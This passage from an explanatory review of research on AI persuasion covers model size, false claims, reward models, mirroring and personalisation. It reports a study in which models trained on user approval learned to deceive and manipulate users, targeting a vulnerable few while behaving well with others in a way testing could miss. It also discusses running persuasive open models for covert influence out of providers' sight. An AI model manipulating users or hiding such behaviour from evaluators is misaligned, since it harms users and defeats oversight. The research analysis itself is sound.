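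This pattern was not detectable among models that companies had trained themselves, where a tenfold increase added 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4o shows why, as its August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

In a direct comparison across all conditions, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. By the study's trend line, a company would need more than a hundred times as much computing to gain that much from size alone. The comparison is fair only if the two versions are equally large, which seems likely, but their sizes are not public.

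Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the versions. The company may have been trying to make GPT-4o more helpful or pleasant and made it more persuasive as a side effect. If so, a developer could release a noticeably more persuasive model without intending to or measuring the change.

### More claims and more errors

The 2025 study is a better test of whether making more claims changes more minds than the expert-human experiments are, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In its third experiment, models made about 22 claims per conversation when told to provide information, 4 when told simply to persuade, and 2 when told to use deep canvassing.

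Across the eight sets of instructions, the number of claims correlated with the persuasive effect at 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation is very uncertain because there are only eight sets to compare (the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99). An instruction to provide information may also change the tone, length and directness of the model's answers.

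The number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect on persuasion. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would add about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.3 points, so most of it must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or replies that suited what the person had just written. Across all the conditions in the study, however, Hackenburg and colleagues attribute 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect to the number of claims.

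Many of the extra claims were false. To check them, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Several of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share:

| Change | Share of claims that were accurate |
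|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to provide information, compared with other instructions | 62% instead of 78% |
| GPT-4.5 told to provide information, third experiment | 72% instead of 82% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | 12.5 points lower |
| Reward model, open models | 2.2 points lower |

The accuracy percentages understate the growth in false claims because the model also made more claims overall. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to provide information, and fewer than 10 with other instructions. At the accuracy rates in the table, that is roughly 16 true claims and 9 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and 2 false.

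The evidence for a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy concerns particular ways of making a model more persuasive. Among the open models with identical training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without a detectable change in persuasion. The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, therefore overstates them by presenting it as a general rule that more persuasive models are less accurate.

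### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

If models became more persuasive and less accurate together, the false claims might be part of the reason they persuade, since an invented statistic can be made as striking as needed. Alternatively, a model producing 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones and invent the rest, in which case the errors are a by-product of making so many claims.

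Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the largest open model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, a change unlikely to have a visible effect on persuasion in either direction.

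The researchers also compared all the conditions in the study and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. This supports the by-product explanation, although it is a correlation.

The false claims may still have had an effect. In the later expert-human experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75). If people had ignored the false claims, leaving them out of the count should have improved the prediction. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

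The simplest reading of both studies is that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. If so, an operator would gain nothing by asking the model to lie, but could gain by not checking its claims, because a model that can make things up can keep adding claims after it runs out of true ones. To confirm this, researchers would have to fix the number of claims and randomly vary how many are true. The section on protections covers whether instructing the model to be accurate solves the problem.

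### Who could build a persuasive model?

The reward model raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive agents and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

However, the small open model relied on a large commercial one to choose its replies. The reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, picked each reply from at least 12 drafts. With supervised fine-tuning and no reward model, the small model reached 6.7 points. A small reward model might have worked as well, but the study did not test one. The comparison is also with an older version of GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version remained almost 3 points ahead.

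A builder would also need data. The researchers trained the reward model on tens of thousands of conversations in which people had rated their opinions before and after. Such ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and the researchers have not published the conversations, to protect participants' privacy. But this obstacle could disappear quickly, because anyone with a trained reward model could share copies of it.

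In the study, the reward model chose only between replies that followed the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would do better if it could choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics.

A newer experiment suggests that fine-tuning alone can help a small model after all. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten divisive issues. Some of the texts came from a version of the same 8-billion-weight Llama model that the researchers had first trained on conspiracy theories. Others came from a version that they had trained further on persuasive arguments. The average changes in attitude on the study's agreement scale were:

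| Source of the texts | Change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy theories | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on pairs of better and worse arguments | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments raised the change from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The final stage, preference optimisation, had no detectable effect. Dalmiere and colleagues note that it reused data from the previous stage, which may have left the model little to learn.

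The result is hard to compare with the null result from the 2025 study. The standard deviation here measures how much people's changes in attitude varied, not how much their attitudes varied, so 0.30 here is not equivalent to 0.30 in the experiments described earlier. Dalmiere and colleagues also report the gain as 73%, but this relative figure depends heavily on the baseline. It rises to about 160% if we first subtract the change among readers of the neutral text.

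The finding also may not carry over to chatbots. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may write so badly that almost any further training would help. The participants read texts rather than having a conversation. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, whereas in the 2025 study a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Something about this experiment, perhaps the instructions or the choice of issues, made it unusually hard for GPT-4 to persuade people. The researchers also did not preregister the study.

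Most people who want a persuasive agent probably do not need to train a model. In the comparison with campaign advertisements, the leading commercial models hardly ever refused to persuade. In the 2025 study, a few lines of instructions increased persuasiveness nearly as much as the reward model did for the open models. Training matters more to someone whose account a company would close, such as the operator of a covert influence campaign. That person could run an open model on their own machines, where no provider can see or stop the conversations.

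### Training on simulated people

Developers can use simulated targets for training as well as testing. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their persuader had only 4 billion weights. The simulated targets faced decisions about matters like health care, money and work, and had hidden reasons for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure.

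After each turn, the software asked the simulated target a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any improvement. A separate reward depended on the target's final decision. In 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models.

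Both rewards were necessary. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only improvements along the way, full agreement fell to 19.2%, because the persuader made its targets more receptive but often failed to get a decision. Similarly, in the petition experiments, different things affected people's attitudes and their decisions to sign.

The success rate depended heavily on which model played the target. On a smaller set of scenarios, it was 52% with the model used in training, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their targets behave like people, and they leave open whether the training would work on humans.

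There is some reason to doubt that fine-tuning makes a model more persuasive with real people. The trained model learned to begin with questions about the target's concerns, and did so in about 80% of conversations. In the 2025 study with real people, drawing out the target's views first was the least effective of the eight strategies. The two studies covered different kinds of decisions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the designers had given their targets hidden concerns for a persuader to discover, and a model trained on such targets will naturally learn to look for them.

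Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) set an even more artificial task in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They trained three small open models to choose between 11 psychological strategies for convincing another model of a false fact, such as that a writer had worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. Training made the models more successful with most strategies.

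Before training, telling a persuader to use repetition also improved its results. In tests by Moore and colleagues, a persuader that only repeated its claim did well against an ordinary language model. Repetition may work on language models for reasons that don't apply to people, so a persuader trained to persuade them could learn habits that a human would find irritating.

### Manipulation learned from user approval

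The developers in all these studies set out to make a model persuasive, but a model can also learn to influence people when its developer only wants satisfied users. Many chatbots let people rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and companies have a reason to train on these ratings because they are plentiful and cheap. But someone may approve of a reply because it flatters or misleads them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an early study of this problem, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

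This result can arise without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the score can be just as high when a user was deceived into feeling helped as when the help was good. The reward model in the 2025 study had a milder side effect of the same kind in conversations with real people. It picked replies for their persuasiveness without penalising errors, and the share of accurate claims fell.

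Williams and Carroll simulated their users and chose how vulnerable to make them. Their experiments therefore show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a weakness where one exists, but not how many real users have one or whether any commercial chatbot has learned to exploit it.

Behaviour like this would be easy to miss in testing. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a tester reads conversations with 50 users chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them is vulnerable, in which case the model would appear well behaved.

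## Do models mirror a person's style, and does mirroring build rapport or change minds?

Mirroring changes how an agent words its argument, whereas the training methods in the last section mostly change what it argues. If the shopkeeper writes short, blunt messages and calls her customers "regulars", a mirroring chatbot would send short, blunt replies about her regulars. Language models do some of this without instructions, although chat versions seem to do it less than the raw models they are built from. In small experiments, people who copied a partner's words got better deals, but users of a chatbot that adapted its style were less satisfied. None of these experiments measured whether mirroring changes anyone's opinion, so there is very little direct evidence on persuasion.

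### Why sounding alike might help

The usual explanation of mirroring is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others developed. Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020), in *When Asking "What" and "How" Helps You Win*, summarise it. People make their speech more like their partner's when they want to get on with them or be understood, which the theory calls convergence. They make it less alike, or diverge, when they want to stress a difference. Either can happen in gestures, accent, tone of voice, choice of topic or single words. (Dialect and slang come up in the section on languages and cultures.)

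Convergence could help a persuader in several ways. The shopkeeper might like a chatbot that sounds like her, and so listen to it longer. An argument in her own vocabulary is easier to follow. She might also take the familiar wording as a sign that the chatbot has paid attention to her, and trust it more.

According to the theory, mirroring should create good feeling only if the listener finds it appropriate, so more of it isn't always better. The shopkeeper might find it patronising to hear her own phrases repeated back to her. Mirroring can also make the speaker look like a follower, which would hurt someone who wants to seem authoritative.

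Whether mirroring counts as manipulation depends on which of these effects the agent relies on. If the chatbot says "regulars" because she will understand it faster, it helps her weigh the argument. Copying her manner so that she feels she is talking to someone like herself comes closer to manipulation, because it gives her no reason to favour the bus lane.

Mirroring also differs from personalisation, which means choosing arguments to suit the person. A chatbot that brings up deliveries because the person runs a shop is personalising, whatever style it writes in.

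### How researchers measure it

The most common measure is language style matching (LSM), which compares how often two speakers use function words such as "the", "to", "not" and "I". These words hold sentences together and carry little meaning of their own, so two people can match closely while disagreeing about everything. For one category of words, the score is:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b + 0.0001)

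Here a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that fall in the category, and the 0.0001 only prevents division by zero. If pronouns make up 12% of the shopkeeper's words and 9% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 3 ÷ 21.0001, or about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers repeat this for eight or nine categories and average the results.

The formula measures relative differences, so a gap of one percentage point barely lowers the score for a common category (12% and 11% give 0.96) but lowers it a lot for a rare one (2% and 1% give 0.67). The score is about 0 if only one speaker uses a category and 1 if neither does. A single "not" in a ten-word message can therefore move one category from a perfect match to no match, which makes scores for short messages unreliable.

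LSM also cannot show who adapted to whom, or whether anyone adapted. Two strangers who both write formally will score high even if they have never read each other's text. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) cites guidance for the software that counts these words. The guidance gives a typical range of 0.83 to 0.94 for conversations and 0.75 to 0.88 for other texts, so a score of 0.8 is not a sign of mirroring.

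### Do models mirror without instructions?

To separate adaptation from ordinary similarity, researchers need to know what a person would have written in the model's place. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, used existing dialogues: everyday conversations written by learners of English, scenes from films, and radio interviews. They gave a model at least the first five turns of a dialogue and had it continue as one of the speakers. For each reply, they had the original speaker's line at that point and a random line from elsewhere in the same collection for comparison.

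They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. The other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, with the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. With three collections of dialogue, this made 48 combinations. The table gives the share of them in which the model's replies resembled the previous turn significantly more than the comparison line did:

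| Feature | More than a random line | More than the human's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 81% | 63% |
| Reuse of the other speaker's words | 85% | 79% |
| Repetition of names | 100% | 35% |
| Function words, by category | 38% to 88% | 10% to 56% |

The models clearly adapted to the conversation, and they usually adapted more than people did in length and word reuse. The evidence is weaker for function words, which most research on human mirroring relies on.

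Blevins and colleagues note that some of the apparent mirroring in their results comes from how the measure works. Only about a quarter of the lines that the models replied to contained a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", and the pretrained models rarely used quantifiers. The measure counts a match when neither the line nor the reply contains one, so these models would usually match even without adapting to their partner.

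The human lines were also an easy standard to beat. None of the dialogues were spontaneous, and in the film scenes, the human lines matched the previous turn better than random lines did in only one of nine categories of function words. The researchers also cut the models' replies off at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. This prevented the long answers chatbots are known for and probably made the models look better at matching length than they would be in real use.

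Instruction-tuned models generally mirrored less than pretrained ones. For example, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its replies, whatever the other person had written. However, the instruction-tuned models repeated names more than people did. Larger models mirrored slightly less than smaller ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

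This pattern suggests that models mirror style for different reasons than people do. Blevins and colleagues think the tendency comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue documents that mostly keep to one style, so matching the earlier text improves its predictions. Further training gives the model its own style, which competes with that tendency.

Durandard and colleagues found little sign of mirroring in real conversations with chatbots. They calculated LSM for about 52,000 English conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Average scores ran from 0.63 for an early Llama model to 0.72 for Claude 2, with GPT-4 at 0.68. These are below the typical range for human conversations and even for unrelated texts. Scores fell slightly between the first and second exchanges and then stayed level, though they should have risen if the models were adapting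 to their users.

The low scores don't prove that chatbots match people worse than other people do. Someone who asks for a cover letter writes a request and receives a letter, and a human assistant wouldn't write the letter in the style of the request either. People also sometimes score below the typical human range. In the negotiation experiment by Muir and colleagues, students typing to each other without instructions to mimic averaged only 0.73, about the same as Claude 2. The finding that scores did not rise during the conversation is stronger, because it compares each conversation with itself.

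The two studies measured different things, so their results disagree less than they seem to. Blevins and colleagues found the clearest convergence in length and repeated words, which LSM doesn't measure, and it was strongest in pretrained models, which few people chat with. The studies' results are fairly close for function words in instruction-tuned models. Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither shows how much the leading chatbots of late 2026 mirror their users.

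Instructing a model to mirror a person's style more closely has a limited effect on its function words. Durandard and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on 300 opening texts. Explaining the LSM formula to the model and asking for a high score raised the average from 0.64 to 0.67. Asking it to be empathetic and supportive did about as well.

Changing how the model picks its words worked better. While the model writes, software compares each word category's share of the text so far with a target share, and makes words from underused categories more likely. The size of this adjustment depends on (target − current) ÷ (target + current), which has the same form as the LSM formula. With a target of 12% pronouns and 9% so far, this is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, so the next word becomes somewhat more likely to be a pronoun. The method raised the average to 0.71. It requires access to the model's internal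 scores for each possible next word, so it suits open models better than commercial chatbots.

### What happens when people copy each other

The best evidence that mirroring affects the other person comes from negotiations, because researchers can tell one side to mimic and measure what each side gets. *Early words that work* (Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur, 2011) used an exercise in which a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate eight issues, such as salary and holidays, and each side scores points for the outcomes. On some issues one side's gain is the other's loss, but on others both can gain by giving up what matters less to them in exchange for what matters more.

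The pairs had an hour to negotiate by typed chat. The researchers told some recruiters to copy their partner's wording, jargon, abbreviations and emoticons during the first ten minutes, and others to do so during the last ten. The candidates had no such instruction. The first experiment, with 66 business students in Thailand, also had a control group in which nobody was told to mimic. The second, with 48 American and Dutch students, did not. The average points were:

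| Experiment | When the recruiter mimicked | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | First ten minutes | 6,182 | 4,982 |
| Thailand | Last ten minutes | 4,345 | 5,309 |
| Thailand | No instruction to mimic | 4,691 | 5,291 |
| United States | First ten minutes | 6,183 | 4,867 |
| United States | Last ten minutes | 4,758 | 6,542 |

Recruiters who mimicked early did better than those who mimicked late in both experiments. Only the first experiment included recruiters who did not mimic at all, which is the most important comparison for a persuasive agent. The difference between early mimicry and no mimicry was borderline (p = 0.056), with 11 pairs in each group. The second experiment had no such group, so it cannot show whether early mimicry helped or late mimicry hurt.

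In the second experiment, early mimicry moved roughly 1,500 points from the candidate to the recruiter, while their combined total stayed at about 11,000. Swaab and colleagues found that candidates' trust in the recruiter statistically accounted for this shift.

The 1,400-point difference seems too large to come from so little mimicry. In the second experiment, trained readers counted the phrases that recruiters repeated or slightly altered. Early mimics did this about three times in the first ten minutes, and late mimics about once. The instruction to mimic may have changed something else, such as how carefully recruiters read their partner's messages. Chance could also have inflated the difference, because the groups were so small.

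Muir and colleagues used the same exercise with 84 students, telling both partners, one partner or neither to mimic. Mimics averaged 5,040 points and the others 3,628. Joint scores also rose with the number of partners mimicking, from 6,909 points when neither did to 10,800 when both did. The researchers left out ten pairs who failed to agree on every issue. Both partners mimicked in six of those pairs, so leaving them out may make mimicry look more effective than it was.

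This experiment shows more clearly what mimicry does, because the researchers compared the partners' use of dozens of categories of words. The instruction raised LSM from 0.73 when neither partner mimicked to 0.82 when both did, but pairs with higher LSM did not get better results. Matching in question words, such as "how" and "why", accounted for the gain in joint points. When one negotiator asks questions and the other copies them, each learns what the other wants, and they can find trades that suit both. The benefit may have come from asking questions rather than from sounding alike.

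People felt more rapport with a partner who mimicked them, rating it 16.8 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 12.3 in pairs where nobody mimicked. Trust and liking did not differ significantly, and rapport did not explain who earned more points. Muir and colleagues had also told the mimics that good rapport was key to a good deal, so the mimics may have been friendlier in other ways.

### Correlations and onlookers

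In a larger body of research, speakers are not told to mimic each other, and researchers examine how language style matching (LSM) relates to the way conversations turn out. Muir and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Police interviews with higher LSM more often ended in a confession, but in one study of negotiations by instant message, pairs with higher LSM were less likely to reach agreement. In another study, the link depended on whether the negotiators had equal power.

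Even a consistent correlation would be hard to interpret. A suspect who has already decided to confess may start to answer in the interviewer's terms, so the decision would cause the matching. Muir and colleagues suggest that language style matching (LSM) may reflect how closely people are attending to each other, which would explain why it can be high in quarrels as well as in friendly talk.

Presidential debates raise a different question, because the people whose opinions matter are watching. Candidates who matched their opponent's style in American debates tended to rise in the polls afterwards. The University of Michigan School of Information's article *Debates linguistic trick boosts poll numbers* gives examples, using a matching score that can be negative and so isn't comparable with the LSM values above:

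| Candidate and debate | Matching score | Change in polls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Ford, first debate of 1976 | 0.02 | +6.5 |
| Jimmy Carter, first debate of 1976 | −0.53 | −2 |
| George W. Bush, first debate of 2000 | 1.43 | +2 |
| Al Gore, first debate of 2000 | −0.41 | −3 |

In both debates, the candidate who matched the opponent's style more closely gained in the polls. But Bush matched his opponent far more closely than Ford matched Carter, and gained less. Ford also lost the 1976 election. A candidate who is performing well may find it easier to match an opponent's style, so the polls may have reflected other parts of the performance.

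These results are also weak evidence about private chats. Ford was echoing Carter's style, not the viewers' own, so any benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from Ford seeming responsive or his answers being easy to follow. The closest case for an agent would be a public argument on social media, where it could match an opponent's style to impress other readers.

### A chatbot that adapted its style

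In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) directly tested mirroring by a language model. They had 162 American adults each hold a ten-minute open conversation with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model.

For half of the participants, the chatbot kept one style, following an instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the other half, before each reply, software counted the function words in the participant's last five messages. It used the counts to write a plain instruction, for example to sound casual and sociable, and added this to the system prompt. Participants did not know which version they had.

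The experiment also varied the picture representing the chatbot. A third of the participants had no picture, a third chose one of seven animals, and a third described a picture for an image model to draw. Combining the three picture conditions with the two styles gave six groups of about 27 people, but the comparison between styles pools them into two groups of about 81.

People were less satisfied with the adaptive style than with the fixed style, by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.009), although Brandt and Wang had preregistered a prediction that the adaptive style would do better. People also found it less personal and less humanlike. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to adapt to the way they talked, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the adaptive style 3.74 and the fixed style 4.14. Ratings of rapport and trust did not differ significantly between the styles.

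The explanation Brandt and Wang favour is that the adaptive chatbot seemed incoherent. If its tone shifts with every few messages, people may feel that they are not dealing with one consistent character. The experiment did not test this, since it did not vary how abruptly the style changed. (The section on personas returns to the value of a stable character.)

Another possibility is that the adaptive chatbot hardly mirrored its users. LSM fell during conversations with the fixed version and held steadier with the adaptive one, but average LSM did not differ significantly between the two. This fits Durandard and colleagues' finding that instructions change a model's use of function words only a little. Brandt and Wang may therefore have tested the effect of changing a chatbot's tone instructions more than the effect of mirroring.

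Those instructions may also have made the adaptive version less warm. The fixed version always had an instruction to be friendly and moderately formal, but the adaptive version might have replied curtly to someone who typed curt messages. If people prefer friendliness whatever their own style, this alone could have lowered their satisfaction.

Some caution is also warranted because Brandt and Wang compared the two styles on seven outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. A strict correction would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007, and the result for satisfaction would narrowly miss it. The finding that people judged the adaptive version less adaptive would still meet it (p = 0.003).

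The pictures had a clearer effect on rapport than the style did. People who designed a picture reported more rapport than people who picked an animal (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). But neither group differed significantly from people with no picture, so the experiment doesn't show that designing a picture builds more rapport than having none.

### Friendliness without mirroring

A second experiment supports the idea that a warm tone matters in its own right. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 Americans a map and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 that guided them to an embassy. One version of the chatbot was warm and encouraging, the other was brief and businesslike, and both kept their style whatever the user wrote. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot.

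People were more satisfied with the friendly version by 0.36 standard deviations, about as much as the adaptive style lost in the experiment by Brandt and Wang. Those who used the friendly version also found the embassy more often (76% compared with 62%). Tone may not be the only reason, because the friendly version also repeated its directions when someone seemed confused. People with written directions did better than those who used either version of the chatbot.

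Derner and colleagues also checked whether people mirrored the chatbot. People did not write longer messages when the chatbot wrote more, and their overall style did not become more like that of the version they were using. Their use of some kinds of words did correlate with the chatbot's, most strongly for words related to work and numbers. But two parties discussing the same route will use many of the same words, and the chatbot may have been copying the user's words.

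The evidence therefore supports a fixed friendly tone more than mirroring, and a fixed tone is simpler for an operator to set up. But this evidence concerns satisfaction and finding an embassy, and neither chatbot argued for a position.

### Could mirroring still change minds?

The case for mirroring as a persuasive technique depends on two claims: that mirroring improves how the target feels about the agent, and that this feeling changes the target's opinion. The negotiation experiments give some support for the first claim between people, but Brandt and Wang's experiment gives none for chatbots.

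The second step is also open to doubt, because in the expert-human experiments, people who relied on warmth and listening did no better than those who relied on facts. If the shopkeeper responds mainly to passenger counts, whether the chatbot calls her customers "regulars" may not matter much.

Mirroring might be better at getting people to agree to requests than at changing their opinions. Swaab and colleagues cite an experiment in which waitresses who copied their customers received bigger tips, and Muir and colleagues cite one in which copying people's words face to face made them more likely to agree to requests for money. In the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes and actions differed. A mirroring agent might therefore get someone to sign or donate without changing their views, but these were encounters between people, and a chatbot may not have the same effect.

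To find out, researchers would need to give the same arguments in a matched style and in a fixed friendly one, check that the matched version really was closer to each person's style, and measure opinions before and after. They would also need far more people than any experiment in this section had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs roughly this many people:

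16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the bus lane example, an experiment with two groups of 81 could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, which is as large as the effect of a whole persuasive conversation. If mirroring added 1 point, more than personalisation added in the 2025 study of 19 models, detecting it would take about 10,000 people per group. Adjusting for people's first ratings could cut this by more than half, but it would still take thousands. Brandt and Wang's experiment did not measure opinions, and it was too small to reliably detect a 1-point effect on them.

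## Does tailoring the argument to the person help?

Personalisation, unlike mirroring, changes the argument to suit what the agent knows about the target. In experiments, arguments that suit the reader are often more persuasive than those that suit somebody else. Their advantage over a good general argument is much less certain, and it was small or absent in the larger political experiments. Many people nonetheless expect personalisation to be the main danger of persuasive agents, because a model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

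### Four things a chatbot could know

The council's chatbot might have the shopkeeper's age, sex, education and party. Political campaigns already hold records like these, which give some indication of people's opinions. But the chatbot still has to guess what a 58-year-old shop owner cares about, and it could guess wrong if, for example, this one cycles to work. The model may also be wrong about the group as a whole, or assume everyone in it holds the most common opinion and write something that reads like a stereotype.

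Personality is harder to find out. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into identifying someone's psychological profile and writing a message to fit it. Software can estimate personality from Facebook likes, posts or card spending, without a questionnaire. A sociable shopkeeper might then read about a livelier street, and a cautious one about safer crossings. Tailoring could help if people weigh the same facts differently, but an error in either step means the message won't fit the person.

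Tailoring the argument to the shopkeeper's stated reasons takes less guesswork. If she writes that she will lose customers who come by car, the chatbot can answer that worry directly. But the answer won't address her main concern if she gave the reason that sounds most respectable instead.

A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations could also avoid repeating arguments that failed. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for selling insurance that records past conversations and, for each customer profile, how persuadable those customers seem, which strategies have worked on them, and how they negotiate. Such records can go out of date, and customers may dislike discovering how much the chatbot has stored about them.

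Tailoring can also work by attracting attention. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes arguments that fit a person from signals that a message is meant for that person. A shop owner who sees her shop mentioned may read more carefully even if everyone gets the same argument. An agent loses this extra attention if it hides its tailoring.

### Compared with what?

Suppose three messages about the bus lane have these invented effects on the shopkeeper's rating. A message written for a different kind of person raises it by 4 points, a message written for her raises it by 6, and the best general message raises it by 7. The apparent benefit of tailoring depends on what the researchers compare it with:

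| Comparison for the tailored message | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|
| No message | 6 − 0 = 6 points |
| Message for a different kind of person | 6 − 4 = 2 points |
| Best general message | 6 − 7 = −1 point |

All three results are correct, but only the last one helps the council decide whether to collect personal data. In this case, the council would do better to send everyone the general message. A general message can easily outperform a tailored one, because the strongest argument for a policy may have nothing to do with who is reading it, and a writer told to suit the reader may leave that argument out.

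### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for matching messages to personality comes from Matz and colleagues, who ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They used GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, which are now several generations old. In the first two studies, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a trait, such as extraverts and introverts. Participants said which advertisement in each pair they found more effective, and also took a personality test.

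In the first study, with 120 people, those one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the extravert's advertisement by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. In the second study, with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted people's choices, but agreeableness did not in either study. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

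These two studies compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, so they don't show whether tailoring works better than an ordinary advertisement. An extravert who prefers the version for extraverts to the one for introverts might like an ordinary iPhone advertisement better than both.

They also measured which advertisement people thought was more effective, not whether anyone wanted the phone more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 study by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, has the same limit. In it, 440 people, and then another 804, rated how persuasive real political advertisements were, and gave higher ratings to those that suited their level of openness. But people's ratings of a persuader do not always match their later behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language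 and apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently affecting donations.

### A correction to the most cited result

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition, such as "students should wear school uniforms", in a ten-minute written debate with a person or GPT-4. They measured participants' opinions before and after the debate. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

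The results are changes in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The baseline is a human opponent without personal information:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

If 30% of people would have agreed with a human opponent, an 81% rise in the odds of agreement would bring that share to about 44%, so the number of people persuaded would rise by much less than 81%.

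The 81.2% increase in odds combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no personal information to some. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect, which is about 49% higher odds (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07).

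Only 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, so the experiment is compatible with tailoring having no benefit or a very large one, and it is not evidence that tailoring failed. It also tested a narrow kind of debate, in which the researchers told GPT-4 to write just one or two sentences per stage. That left little room for the long, fact-filled replies that later models used against expert humans.

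Dalmiere and colleagues still cite the larger figure, 81.2%, as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Their experiment cannot test that claim, because every model in it wrote tailored texts and the control group read neutral texts instead of untailored persuasive ones.

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly tailored a language model's messages to the reader.

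### Right details, wrong details and no details

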